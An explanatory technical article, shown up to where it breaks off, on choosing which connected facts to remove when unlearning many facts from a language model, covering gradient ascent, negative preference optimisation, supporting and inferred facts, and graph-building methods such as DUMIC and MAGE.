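# Building forget sets for unlearning many facts with a knowledge graph

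## Why deleting the listed facts is not enough

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses one particular piece of what it learned and keeps the rest. In large language models, the text generators behind chatbots, that piece is often a fact. Developers train these models on text from across the web, and the models can memorise and repeat parts of it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), identifies personal, copyrighted and outdated information as the problematic material.

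Much of the pressure for unlearning comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "right to erasure", lets people require an organisation to erase personal data about them when one of several grounds applies. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) described this as one of the GDPR rights that people exercise most often. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) observe that machine-learning researchers tend to assume the right covers trained models, although the legal question is unsettled. Pressure also comes from copyright holders, including several newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles.

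A model's knowledge is spread over its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so there is no clean way to find and delete one fact as one would delete a row from a database. The thorough remedy is to remove the text containing the fact from the training data and train a new model from the beginning. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, objected that large models are far too expensive to retrain for every request. Most unlearning methods therefore train the existing model a little further on chosen examples.

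Those examples come in two sets. Developers use the forget set to train the model to forget, and the retain set to keep its other knowledge intact. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard setup, in which the forget set is part of the original training data, the retain set is the rest, and the ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had been trained only on the retain set. This setup is poorly suited to requests about facts. A fact may come from records that nobody can identify, as Xu and colleagues note, so developers usually write the forget examples themselves. They also use only a sample of the remaining data as the retain set.

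### From a fact to a training example

Researchers who study connected facts write each one as a triple of subject, relation and object. "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross" becomes (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). The example comes from *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), for which Wu, Yadav and colleagues invented a hundred people and their family ties to study the problem. The subject always comes first, so (Reid Perry, father, Richard Perry), from the same data, means that Reid's father is Richard.

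A knowledge graph is a set of triples. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning on such graphs, uses the standard definition, in which people, places and things are nodes and each relation is a labelled edge between two of them. Each edge is one fact. Researchers use the graph to represent what a model knows, but the model itself contains no such graph, so "deleting an edge" is shorthand for turning the triple back into language and training the model on the result.

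Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, wrote 19 sentence templates and drew one at random for each fact on their list. Wu and colleagues paired facts with short questions, such as "What is the birth year of Sloane Lee?", with the answer "1908". For family ties, they used questions like "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?", with the answer "Father". The model has to supply the object of the fact in the birth-year question and the relation in the family question, so it could stop giving one and still give the other.

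For that reason, some researchers train on several wordings of each fact. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) use facts such as that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. They write a direct question (how many seconds after liftoff did it happen?) and a reverse one (which shuttle broke apart at 73 seconds?), then expand each into ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. The reverse question helps distinguish a model that has lost the fact from one that only avoids it when the topic is named. The thirty resulting training examples all express a single fact, so rewording makes the forget set longer without adding other facts from the graph.

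### Two ways of training a model to forget

Two training objectives recur in this literature. The older and simpler one is gradient ascent. A language model learns by predicting text, and a number called the loss measures how badly it predicts. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that answer. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. Gradient ascent, which Jang and colleagues introduced for unlearning in language models, adjusts them to raise the loss on the forget set, hoping to reverse the original learning. But the loss has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues use a small classifier to show that an example the model has already forgotten still pushes the parameters with constant strength. Training therefore keeps changing the parameters long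 after the fact is gone and eventually ruins the model's other abilities, which they call catastrophic collapse. Anyone using plain gradient ascent has to stop training before this happens.

Negative preference optimisation adds a brake. It compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and lowers the probability of the old answer relative to that copy. Let $r$ be the answer's present probability divided by its original one, $\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. Training minimises

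$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget set}}\left[\log(1+r^{\beta})\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer picks. This quantity cannot fall below zero. Its gradient, the direction and size of each push on the parameters, is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the old answer becomes improbable. How soon the brake bites depends on $\beta$. Suppose that an answer has dropped to a thousandth of its original probability. With $\beta = 1$ the push is down to about a five-hundredth of what gradient ascent would apply. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Wu and colleagues used, it is still about two thirds. As $\beta$ approaches zero the method turns into gradient ascent.

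Neither objective, as it stands, refers to anything outside the forget set. The usual repair is to add a retain term, which is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and to minimise a weighted sum of the two:

$$\lambda_F\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda_R\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain set}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

A larger $\lambda_R$ gives more weight to keeping the retained facts, but may weaken the forgetting. Another version penalises the model when its answers on the retain set differ from the original model's. Wang and colleagues train with both objectives, each with and without a retain term.

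Bogen and colleagues classify negative preference optimisation as output suppression, which makes an answer less likely without guaranteeing that the information has left the parameters. They would therefore hesitate to call any of this removal. Their description is fair, so "forgotten" here can mean only that the model no longer gives the answer when someone asks for it.

Both objectives work with any list of examples, and neither determines which facts belong on it. Researchers can therefore study what to delete separately from how to train, and Wang and colleagues offer their method for choosing facts as an addition to existing unlearning algorithms.

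### The Flores and Ross family

Suppose that Camila Flores asks a company to remove the fact that Wyatt Ross is her child, which is the target fact. The company puts it in the forget set, trains the model, and confirms that the model no longer gives this fact when asked. But the model still holds two other facts, that Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross. Anyone who asks for both can combine them to recover the target, even if the model does no reasoning itself.

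The two remaining facts are supporting facts, meaning facts that let someone infer the target, either alone or with other facts. Together they form a supporting path from Camila to her husband to the boy. If the graph also contains "Wyatt Ross's mother is Camila Flores", someone can infer the target from that edge alone, although it is a different triple from the one on the list.

Target-only unlearning, which Wu and colleagues call superficial, trains the model to forget only the listed facts. Deep unlearning, also their term, removes a target so that it can no longer be inferred from what the model retains. In the Flores case, deleting the target and either of the two supporting facts is enough if no other path leads to the target, but often one does. Wang and colleagues give an example from the Harry Potter novels, in which the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings and the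 model also retains the facts that both are children of Arthur and Molly. Deleting Arthur's tie to Ron is not enough, because the target can still be inferred from Molly's ties to both children. Every path has to lose at least one fact, and finding the smallest set of facts to delete is a minimum cut problem.

Supporting facts can themselves be inferred from other facts. If the company deletes "Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross" but leaves "Xavier Ross's child is Wyatt Ross", the deleted fact still follows from the one that stayed. A request that names one fact can therefore require deleting facts about much of a family.

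Retraining from scratch would not solve the problem either. A new model trained without the sentence about Camila and Wyatt, but with the sentences about Xavier, would still support the same deduction. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, one training text mentions that Carlos will attend a party at Susan's home on Thursday, and another mentions that her home is in Philadelphia. Together they imply that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though no training text states this. Deep unlearning therefore requires more than retraining without the deleted text, which is the field's usual gold standard.

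These inferences are uncertain, but a good guess about someone's private life can do much the same harm as a certainty. Carlos might join the party by video call, as Bogen and colleagues concede, and Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. In the invented families the deduction holds because Wu and colleagues made it a formal rule, but real families are less tidy. The problem is therefore one of degree. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who is chief executive of a company. Reports that this person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions each support that fact to a different degree, and none of them proves it. The paper's definition of unlearning accordingly limits how strongly a capable judge could infer the target, whereas Wu and colleagues ask only whether fixed rules yield it. Whether a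 fact can be inferred always depends on the reasoner assumed.

Deep unlearning also only prevents the model from deducing a deleted fact from other facts it still holds. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who supplies facts about a person in the prompt and lets the model fill in the rest. If everyone in town knows whom Camila married, deleting her marriage from the model protects nothing, and it would have been better to delete the fact of who Wyatt's father is. The graph alone doesn't show which facts people already know.

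### One target or a list, and how much to delete

Published work studies unlearning in two settings. In the single-fact setting, researchers remove one target at a time. Wu and colleagues did this separately for 55 facts and averaged the results. In the multi-fact setting, researchers remove many targets in one training run, as Wang and colleagues do with 100. The single-fact setting makes it easier to see the downsides of one deletion, but the multi-fact setting is closer to practice, since an organisation that receives deletion requests will have many to deal with. Wu and colleagues also say that more targets make the task harder.

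Targets on the same list can affect each other. If Camila's marriage is also on the list, deleting it already breaks the path to her child, so protecting the second target requires no further deletions along that path. But a retain set sampled from one target's neighbourhood may include a supporting fact of another target, and the retain term then trains the model to keep a fact that reveals that other target. Peleg and colleagues see a related danger in benchmarks that use a model-built graph to decide which facts to forget and which to retain, because facts can end up in the wrong group.

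A forget set can be too small or too large. Peleg and colleagues distinguish under-forgetting, when the target resurfaces under another wording or an indirect question, from over-forgetting, when the model also loses facts unrelated to the request. Unlearning only the target risks under-forgetting. The company could instead delete every family tie of Camila, Xavier and Wyatt. Nobody could then infer the target from those ties, but the model would also lose who Xavier's parents are and whether Wyatt has a sister, which Camila never asked for and which may have no bearing on her request. This unneeded loss is called collateral forgetting, and it can extend beyond the forget set because training on one fact may damage others nearby. Bogen and colleagues give an absurd example with Spiderman, where to be safe one could remove everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and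 the human form.

Between these extremes, the company has to delete a true and possibly harmless fact that nobody listed, either the one about the marriage or the one about the father. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists deciding what knowledge to erase and what to preserve among the field's persistent challenges.

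## Deciding which connected facts fall within the request

A target fact has many neighbours in the graph, which relate to it in different ways. Suppose the target fact is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. The graph may also hold the same relationship recorded from Wyatt's side, the marriage that helps to reveal it, the uncle Wyatt has because of it, and unrelated facts about Camila, such as her year of birth. Before choosing particular facts to delete, a developer has to decide which of these kinds of facts the request covers.

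### Restatements and inverse relations

The triple "Wyatt Ross's mother is Camila Flores" reveals the target by itself, and so does a copy of the target that uses an alias. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark that covers six types of logical connection, includes substitution, where whatever is true of a person under one name is also true under another. If the graph also lists Camila under a married name, the copy of the target under that name belongs in the forget set too.

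The forget set must always include these edges, because training a model to forget a fact in one direction doesn't reliably remove it in the other. In one experiment from *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to forget facts about real people. Each training sentence began with the person's name, and the training suppressed only what came after it. They then tested the model on things it had known before the training. Given the name, it still completed 23.9% of the facts. Given a description with the name blanked out, it still supplied the name 80.1% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, showed a smaller gap, 37.6% against 55.3%. The descriptions came from Wikipedia and contain more clues than a single reversed triple would, so part of the gap may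 exist because supplying the name was the easier task.

*Erasing Without Remembering*, a 2026 ACL paper, tests 15 unlearning methods on data that rephrase the forgotten fact, replace its subject, reverse its relation, or require one step of reasoning from it. Only the reasoning data involve a fact other than the target, so only they raise the question of what else to delete.

### Working backward to supporting facts

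Backward propagation starts from the target and looks for its supporting facts, which in the Flores case are the marriage and the identity of Wyatt's father. Wei and colleagues give an example in which the supporting facts differ much more in how general they are. After the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano has been unlearned, a model may still retain the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, from which the target can be inferred. Deleting either fact breaks the inference, but deleting the one about Mount Fuji's summit does less damage, because a model without the general fact about how craters form is worse at answering questions about many other mountains.

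A supporting fact may therefore be kept if another fact on each of its paths is removed. One can choose which fact to remove using logical rules or, as Wang and colleagues do, a minimum cut. A supporting fact may also be kept if the inference it supports is too weak to matter, though that depends on how good a guess the requester will tolerate.

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) defines unlearning as successful if nobody can recover the targets from the model and its performance on unrelated data holds up. This definition does not cover facts that follow from the targets.

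### Working forward to consequences

Suppose that Camila has a brother, Daniel. Since Wyatt is her child, Daniel is Wyatt's uncle. Forward propagation looks for consequences like this one in order to remove facts the model could derive only by using the target. Backward propagation, by contrast, stops someone from reconstructing the target itself.

Let $H$ be the facts the model holds, $t$ the target and $D$ the facts the developer deletes, including $t$. The backward condition is that nobody can infer $t$ from the remaining facts, $H \setminus D$. The forward condition is that every fact in $H \setminus D$ has at least one source that does not rely on $D$. A deletion can meet either condition and fail the other. If the company deletes the target and the marriage, and no other path exists, nobody can infer that Wyatt is Camila's child. But the model may still hold that Camila is a mother,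 even though the only source for that fact was the deleted target. If the company instead deletes the target and the fact that Camila is a mother, it removes that consequence, but people can still infer the target from the marriage and the identity of Wyatt's father.

Of the two conditions, the forward one is closer to retraining without the deleted text, because a retrained model would lack whatever it could have learned only from that text.

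Some facts are both consequences and supporting facts. "Daniel is Wyatt's uncle" follows from the target, but if Camila is Daniel's only sibling, someone could also use it to infer the target. Independent support can excuse a consequence from forward deletion, but it has no bearing on the backward condition, because the fact reveals the target wherever the model learned it. It therefore makes sense to check first whether a consequence reveals the target, and to ask where it came from only if it does not.

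### Breaking one link in a chain

In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether making a model forget a fact also stops it from answering questions that depend on that fact. They used MQuAKE, a set of questions based on the public knowledge base Wikidata, in which each answer depends on a chain of two to four facts. Their example, "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?", requires both (Tesla, chief executive officer, Elon Musk) and (Elon Musk, place of birth, Pretoria). They trained two small models to forget single facts, usually one per chain, then tested them on the chain questions. They counted a correct answer as known if it ranked first among the model's predictions.

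With negative preference optimisation and a retain term, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 99.2% to 66.8% on the deleted facts and from 98.1% to 90.0% on the chain questions that used them. Phi-3.5-Mini is a better test of whether a model can still answer chain questions after forgetting those facts, because Llama still gave two thirds of them. Phi's score on the deleted facts fell from 89.1% to 36.6%, while its score on the chain questions rose from 81.4% to 88.5%.

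Choi and colleagues also measured how much the models' written answers overlapped with the correct ones. By this measure, Phi did get worse on the chain questions, falling from 52.6 to 26.9. But it fell nearly as far on chains with no deleted fact, from 53.8 to 31.9, so most of that loss looks like general damage. Larger forget sets lowered the chain scores further and also lowered scores on the retained questions.

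Choi and colleagues moved any fact that appeared in more than two chain questions into the retain set, so the models never had to forget the facts with the most consequences. The experiment therefore provides limited evidence about unlearning well-connected facts.

It is also debatable whether the chain answers should have been removed. Choi and colleagues treated every question that used a deleted fact as something to forget, while conceding that people may disagree about how many hops a deletion should reach. In one of their examples, the model had to name the continent of the sports team Castres Olympique's country of origin. Before any unlearning, it placed the team in the United Kingdom instead of France and still correctly answered "Europe". An answer that stays correct when the country is wrong hardly depends on the deleted fact, so a request to forget the team's country need not extend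 to its continent.

Choi and colleagues propose MUNCH, which blocks the consequences of a forgotten fact when someone asks about them. They acknowledge that it removes nothing from the model's parameters. MUNCH splits a question into steps, has the original model answer each one, and refuses to reply if the unlearned model assigns a low probability to any of those answers. This cut Llama's score on the affected chains from 90.0% to 7.4%, but also lowered its score on the chains it should have kept from 95.4% to 86.2%. The operator must also keep running the original model, which is awkward for a privacy request because that model still has the fact.

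### Consequences with support of their own

To apply the forward condition, a developer needs to know which facts rest on which. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, worked out a procedure for AI agents that keep a written memory between conversations, as a medical assistant might. They arrange the memory as a graph in which raw records lead to summaries ($S$), reflections ($R$) and knowledge-graph entries ($K$). An edge in this graph means that one item derives from another. For a set of raw records to delete, $D_F$, they define the dependency closure as

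$$\mathrm{Dep}(D_F)=\{\,v\in S\cup R\cup K \;\mid\; m\leadsto v \text{ for some } m\in D_F\,\},$$

where $m\leadsto v$ means that a chain of derivations leads from record $m$ to item $v$. The closure contains everything that rests on a deleted record, even in part.

Their formal rule removes the whole closure, but the procedure they then describe uses reference counting and removes less. Each item has a counter of its sources, deleting a source lowers the counter, and the item is removed only when the counter reaches zero. Suppose Camila tells the assistant that Wyatt is her son and Daniel is her brother, and Daniel separately mentions his nephew Wyatt. The entry "Daniel is Wyatt's uncle" now has two sources. If the company deletes Camila's message, the formal rule removes the entry, but under reference counting the counter drops from two to one and the entry stays. Keeping the entry is the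 better result, because Daniel's message alone would have given the assistant this fact.

When the graph consists of facts rather than records and summaries, reference counting has to count complete derivations instead of individual premises, because a consequence often needs two premises. The uncle fact in Camila's message depends on both the son fact and the brother fact, and loses its support if either is removed. Inverse facts also cause a problem because each follows from the other. "Wyatt's father is Xavier" and "Xavier's child is Wyatt" keep each other's counters above zero even when nothing else supports them. A developer can avoid this by starting from the facts that have an outside source and keeping only those and whatever follows from them.

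Facts in a language model's weights are harder to handle because the model has no record of where they came from. An agent can record each derivation as it writes to memory, but for facts in the weights, someone has to estimate whether a consequence has support independent of the target, for example by searching for texts that state the consequence without mentioning the target.

On three sets of medical questions, the memory procedure cut accuracy on the items to forget from 78% to 14%, from 84% to 30% and from 68% to 26%. Accuracy on the retained items changed by at most two percentage points. This is consistent with the counter sparing shared items, but the figures combine those items with the rest.

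*Agentic Unlearning* also covers the model's weights, because an agent that has lost a record may regenerate the fact from its parameters and write it back into memory. The procedure therefore cleans the memory first and then trains the model. On one of the question sets, the complete agent answered 89.3% of the forget questions correctly before unlearning. This fell to 85.7% after cleaning the memory alone, 74.3% after training the model alone, and 73.0% after doing both. Training the model accounted for nearly all of the drop, but the agent still answered most of the questions correctly.

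### How far forgetting spreads by itself

A developer could skip much of this work if forgetting one fact automatically weakened whatever depends on it. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how changes spread in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o generate knowledge graphs for biology, economics, history and physics, and sort the nodes into root (broad concepts), intermediate (subtopics) and leaf (specific items). They then changed a model's knowledge at one level, using either unlearning or knowledge editing (which replaces one fact with another), and gave it multiple-choice questions about the target and about related facts several steps away.

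Editing tended to disturb related facts, while unlearning tended to leave them intact. In a tally of failures, incomplete forgetting was 35% for unlearning and 20% for editing, and unwanted spreading was 15% for unlearning and 35% for editing. This agrees with the result in *Breaking Chains*.

The measurements behind the comparison are less reliable than the tally suggests. Luo and colleagues measure under-spreading after unlearning by accuracy on the multi-step questions, and over-spreading after editing by one minus that accuracy. A model that answers 75% of these questions correctly would thus score 75 for under-spreading after unlearning but 25 for over-spreading after editing, so the two scores cannot be compared directly. Their version of unlearning also trains the model towards a replacement fact, which makes it closer to editing than to deletion. They report the worst over-spreading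 at the higher nodes in their introduction but at the lower nodes in their results section, so the paper gives no firm guidance on whether broad or specific facts need the wider forget set.

They also report that accuracy held up on reversed questions but levelled off or fell on direct ones. That would fit with what Yamashita and colleagues saw, but the accuracies they plot lie roughly between 15% and 30%, and guessing on these four-option questions would get 25%.

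Forgetting spreads to facts that merely resemble the target. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compares the parameter changes associated with different facts and estimates that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Neither fact implies the other, so the Madrid fact is outside the request and, if listed at all, should go in the retain set. Consequences of the target that fall within the request have to be listed explicitly in the forget set, because training on the target alone may not reliably remove them.

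### Requests that name an entity

Camila might instead ask the company to remove everything about her. Her year of birth and her marriage would then be targets themselves. Yamashita and colleagues call this concept unlearning, where the concept is every triple in which the entity appears as subject or object. They test it in two ways, which they illustrate with Harry Potter. In node unlearning, the model should not name the entity when given facts about it, so it should not answer "Who defeated Voldemort?" with "Harry Potter". In edge unlearning, the model should not supply the facts when given the name, so it should not reply "Hogwarts" when asked where Harry Potter studied.

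For supporting paths, an entity request is simpler than a fact request. Every path from Camila to Wyatt starts with one of Camila's edges, so deleting all her edges cuts every path without any search. But this also removes everything else the model learned about her and some of what it learned about other people, since her marriage is also a fact about Xavier. The definition covers only triples that contain the entity's name, so it misses facts that refer to her indirectly, such as "Wyatt's mother is a dentist."

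In this setting, the developer isn't given a list of facts. Yamashita and colleagues prompted the model for triples about the person, checked them with the original model, and trained on them, repeating the prompt as the forgetting progressed. They also trained on model-written descriptions of the person. *Confess What You Know* (2026) also builds the forget set from statements the model generates, starting with only the entity's name.

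When 30 real people were each removed separately, the method reduced accuracy on the target person to zero, both at naming them from a description and at supplying facts about them. Plain gradient ascent on Wikipedia text did the same, but it also removed most of what the models knew about other people. Mistral could then name only 9.3% of the other people it had previously identified from descriptions, and supply 12.4% of the facts about them. With the new method, which also used gradient ascent, these figures were 69.8% and 84.0%. For Llama they were 49.3% and 70.3%, so removing one person still left it unable to identify about half of the others it had previously recognised.

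A more complete forget set did less harm to the model's knowledge of other people. The triples that Mistral produced initially covered only 38.0% of the known facts about each target person. When Yamashita and colleagues prompted it with a list of relation types, such as place of birth, coverage rose to 88.0%, and the share of other people it could still name rose from 69.8% to 74.2%. For Llama, that share rose more, from 49.3% to 66.9%. The researchers do not isolate the reason, but if the triples cover more of the target's facts, the less precise training on whole descriptions may have less left to remove.

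A request for one fact does not extend this far, since Camila's year of birth does nothing to reveal who her son is.

### Which edges to consider

The examples below assume that the target is "Wyatt is Camila's child".

| Kind of edge | Example | Delete it when | It may stay when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement or inverse | Wyatt's mother is Camila | Always | Never |
| Supporting fact | Camila's husband is Xavier | Some path through it would otherwise remain intact | Other deletions break every path through it |
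| Consequence | Daniel is Wyatt's uncle | It helps to reveal the target, or has no other source | It has another source and does not help to reveal the target |
| Other edge of the entity | Camila's year of birth | The request is for everything about Camila | The request is only for the target |
| Similar but unconnected fact | Who another family's child is | Never | Always |

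## Obtaining a graph of what the model knows

In the Flores examples, the graph was given. In practice, a developer has to build one that describes what the model has learned, which may differ from what is true. A public knowledge graph contains many facts that a particular model never learned, and training the model to forget those does harm for no benefit. A model has also learned links that no reference work contains, including false ones, and a chain of false links can lead to a true target.

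Wei and colleagues found a case like this. The target fact was that Mooresville, North Carolina, is in Iredell County. The model placed Mooresville in neighbouring Mecklenburg County, Mecklenburg County in the town of Pineville, and Pineville in Iredell County. Together these links lead to the right county, but all three are false, so a graph of true facts would contain none of them.

Models also differ in what they recall about the same subject. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built graphs of what Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o recall about Taylor Swift. The three graphs had few nodes in common. All three contained her date of birth and the word "American", but only Llama-3-8B's contained her full name. A developer who replaces the model therefore needs a new graph.

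The published methods differ mainly in where they get the names to ask the model about. These names can come from a public graph, from the model's own statements about a target fact, or from repeatedly questioning the model about a person when the developer has only that person's name.

### Questions guided by a public graph

A model has no list of the entities and relations it knows, and nobody can ask it about every possible triple. Wei and colleagues therefore take candidate triples from YAGO3-10, a public graph that draws on Wikipedia, Wikidata and the dictionary database WordNet. YAGO3-10 has over a million triples, 123,182 entities and 37 types of relation. The researchers use the model's answers to decide which candidates enter their graph.

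The search begins at the target's subject. It collects every entity within three hops of the subject in YAGO3-10 and queries the model on whether each relation holds between the subject and each of those entities. If the model answers yes with enough confidence, the search adds the triple to the graph and continues from the triple's object. It then checks which of the entities it has reached link to the target's object, and keeps only chains of at most three facts from subject to object. Because candidates can be up to three hops away, the resulting graph can contain direct links between entities that YAGO3-10 connects only through others.

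The model answers each question with Yes, No or Unknown. Adding the Unknown option made it more cautious and more accurate. Wei and colleagues also tried giving the model two entities and a list of relations and asking which ones applied, but it often made up relations. To choose the wording of the question, they had GPT-4 write several versions and tested them on 370 true triples and 370 plausible false ones, with ten of each for every relation.

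Building the graph took about 20 seconds per target on Qwen2.5-7B. The method can only find facts about entities that YAGO3-10 lists, which is a serious gap for privacy requests because someone like Camila Flores is unlikely to appear in Wikipedia. The list of relations is also limited. No relation covers "attends board meetings", from the earlier example of the chief executive. The list includes "has child" but no relation from a child to a parent, and the search only follows edges forward, so it could not go from Ron Weasley to his father and then to Ginny. A developer could fix this by adding the inverse of every relation.

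The search also retains chains that connect the two ends without supporting the target. For the target that the politician Benjamin Butler belonged to the Greenback Party, one chain ran through the city of Portsmouth and an organisation that, according to the model, the city had created. Wei and colleagues built their graphs to test unlearning, and the judge that reads them can ignore such a chain, but a developer who uses the graph to choose deletions has to remove the chain first.

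### How sure the model has to be

A model's raw probability for Yes may not reflect how likely that answer is to be right. If the probabilities were reliable, answers with a probability of 0.8 would be right about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It was 0.475 for Llama-3-8B, because the model was right far more often than its probabilities implied. It was 0.083 for Qwen2.5-7B.

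Wei and colleagues correct this with temperature scaling, which adjusts all the probabilities with a single number $T$. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for answer $i$, the calibrated probability is

$$P_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A $T$ below 1 makes the model more confident and a $T$ above 1 makes it less confident, but the most likely answer stays the same. After scaling, the errors fell to 0.031 for Llama and 0.067 for Qwen. Wang and colleagues use the same technique with temperatures of 1.6 for Qwen3.5-27B and 1.3 for Gemma4-31B, which made both of these larger models less confident. On held-out examples, the error fell from 0.144 to 0.062 for Qwen3.5-27B but only from 0.077 to 0.075 for Gemma4-31B.

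Wei and colleagues then summarise the three probabilities by their entropy, which measures how spread out they are:

$$H=-\sum_{i\in\{\text{Yes},\,\text{No},\,\text{Unknown}\}}P_i\log_2P_i.$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability and about 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely. A triple enters the graph if Yes is the most likely answer and $H$ is at most 1 bit. Suppose that, for "Camila's husband is Xavier", the calibrated probabilities are 0.85 for Yes, 0.10 for No and 0.05 for Unknown. Then

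$$H = 0.85(0.234)+0.10(3.322)+0.05(4.322)\approx 0.75,$$

and the marriage enters the graph.

This rule can produce odd results because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is split between the other two answers. With 0.55 for Yes and 0.45 for No, the entropy is 0.99 bits and the triple passes, although the model is nearly undecided. With 0.70 for Yes, 0.20 for No and 0.10 for Unknown, the entropy is 1.16 bits and the triple fails. At exactly 1 bit, the probability of Yes can be anything from 0.5 to 0.773. A threshold on the probability of Yes would be easier to interpret. Making either threshold stricter would exclude more of the weakly held facts, which Wei and colleagues found still help someone infer a target.

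Another problem with the calibration is that half of the triples in the test set were true, whereas most of the triples in a search are false, because the search tries every relation on every pair. If one candidate in a hundred were true, and the model affirmed every true one and 2% of the false ones, the graph would contain about two false edges for each true one. Some of the false edges may be real false beliefs, like those about Mooresville, but others may be links that the model accepts when they are suggested and would never produce unprompted.

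### A search that starts from the model's own answers

Wang and colleagues' method, DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts), searches without a public graph. It prompts the model for facts about the target's subject and takes the entities in the answer as candidates for the next step. It repeats this for each entity it reaches, building a tree of paths until it reaches the target's object or the step limit.

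A relevant entity may be present in the model's intermediate layers but missing from its answer. DUMIC looks for such entities with the Jacobian lens, which decodes an intermediate layer into likely words. Many of these words are noise or fragments, so DUMIC discards those with a probability below 0.0001 and turns the rest into full names where it can. It does this for the first three objects in each answer and adds at most three new entities for each, or nine per step. The total number of candidates per step is limited to 50.

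DUMIC then prompts the model to name the relation, if any, between each candidate and the current entity. It drops the candidate if the model names none. A similar open-ended question led the models of Wei and colleagues to make up relations, so DUMIC relies on later checks to catch mistakes. At the last permitted step, DUMIC only tests whether each entity it has reached connects to the target's object. This saves a lot of work because the tree is widest there.

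DUMIC filters the paths that reach the object in two steps. First, a language model judges whether the facts on each path support the target, using no other knowledge. It should reject a chain like the one through Portsmouth. The surviving paths form the target's supporting subgraph. DUMIC then turns each fact in the subgraph into a multiple-choice question with four answers and an Unknown option, and keeps the fact only if the model picks the right answer with enough confidence.

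Wang and colleagues tested the search on 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels for each model. For comparison, they also built a reference graph from the novels' text and searched it.

| | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| **Entities the model names** | | |
| Paths before filtering | 1,018 | 2,407 |
| Paths retained | 828 | 2,218 |
| Targets with at least one retained path | 76% | 91% |
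| **Named entities plus those from intermediate layers** | | |
| Paths before filtering | 2,632 | 3,343 |
| Paths retained | 1,376 | 2,618 |
| Targets with at least one retained path | 93% | 96% |
| **Reference graph from the novels** | | |
| Paths retained | 2,794 | 3,197 |
| Targets with at least one retained path | 100% | 100% |

The intermediate layers helped, especially with Gemma, but they also brought in many bad paths. On Gemma they added 1,614 paths before filtering and only 548 after. On Qwen they added 936 before and 400 after. Without the filters, a developer would have broken many useless paths.

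The reference graph still yielded about twice as many paths as the full search on Gemma. To build it, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro extract entities and relations from all seven books, with a second pass to catch what the first missed. They merged aliases such as Lily Evans and Lily Potter, and added inverse relations and other relations the text only implies. The resulting graph had 1,862 entities and 4,122 triples, which they then filtered by what each model knew. This suggests a developer who has the text behind the facts should extract a graph from it and check that graph against the model, perhaps adding a search like DUMIC's for links missing from the text.

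The comparison favours the reference graph, because the 100 targets were the ones with the most supporting paths in it. For the same reason, the search would probably cover fewer ordinary targets. A target counts as covered if the search finds one path, although a single missed path may be enough to infer the target. Some missed paths will break anyway, because they share a fact with a path the search found.

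The search averaged 80.2 seconds per target on Qwen and 157.9 on Gemma. These averages come from runs of 200 targets in which DUMIC reused its answers about entities that several targets shared, so a single request could take longer.

### Mining from a name alone

Both of these searches need a target fact. Li and colleagues propose MAGE (Memory-Graph Guided Erasure) for requests that give only a name or a short description. They argue that asking people to submit the facts they want removed is risky, because the list may leak and the company may struggle to check whether it contains facts about someone else. MAGE therefore suits Camila's request to remove everything about her better than her request about Wyatt.

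MAGE asks the model for short statements about the person $N$ times and extracts the entities from each response. The score of an entity $v$ is the share of responses that mention it:

$$s(v)=\frac{n(v)}{N},$$

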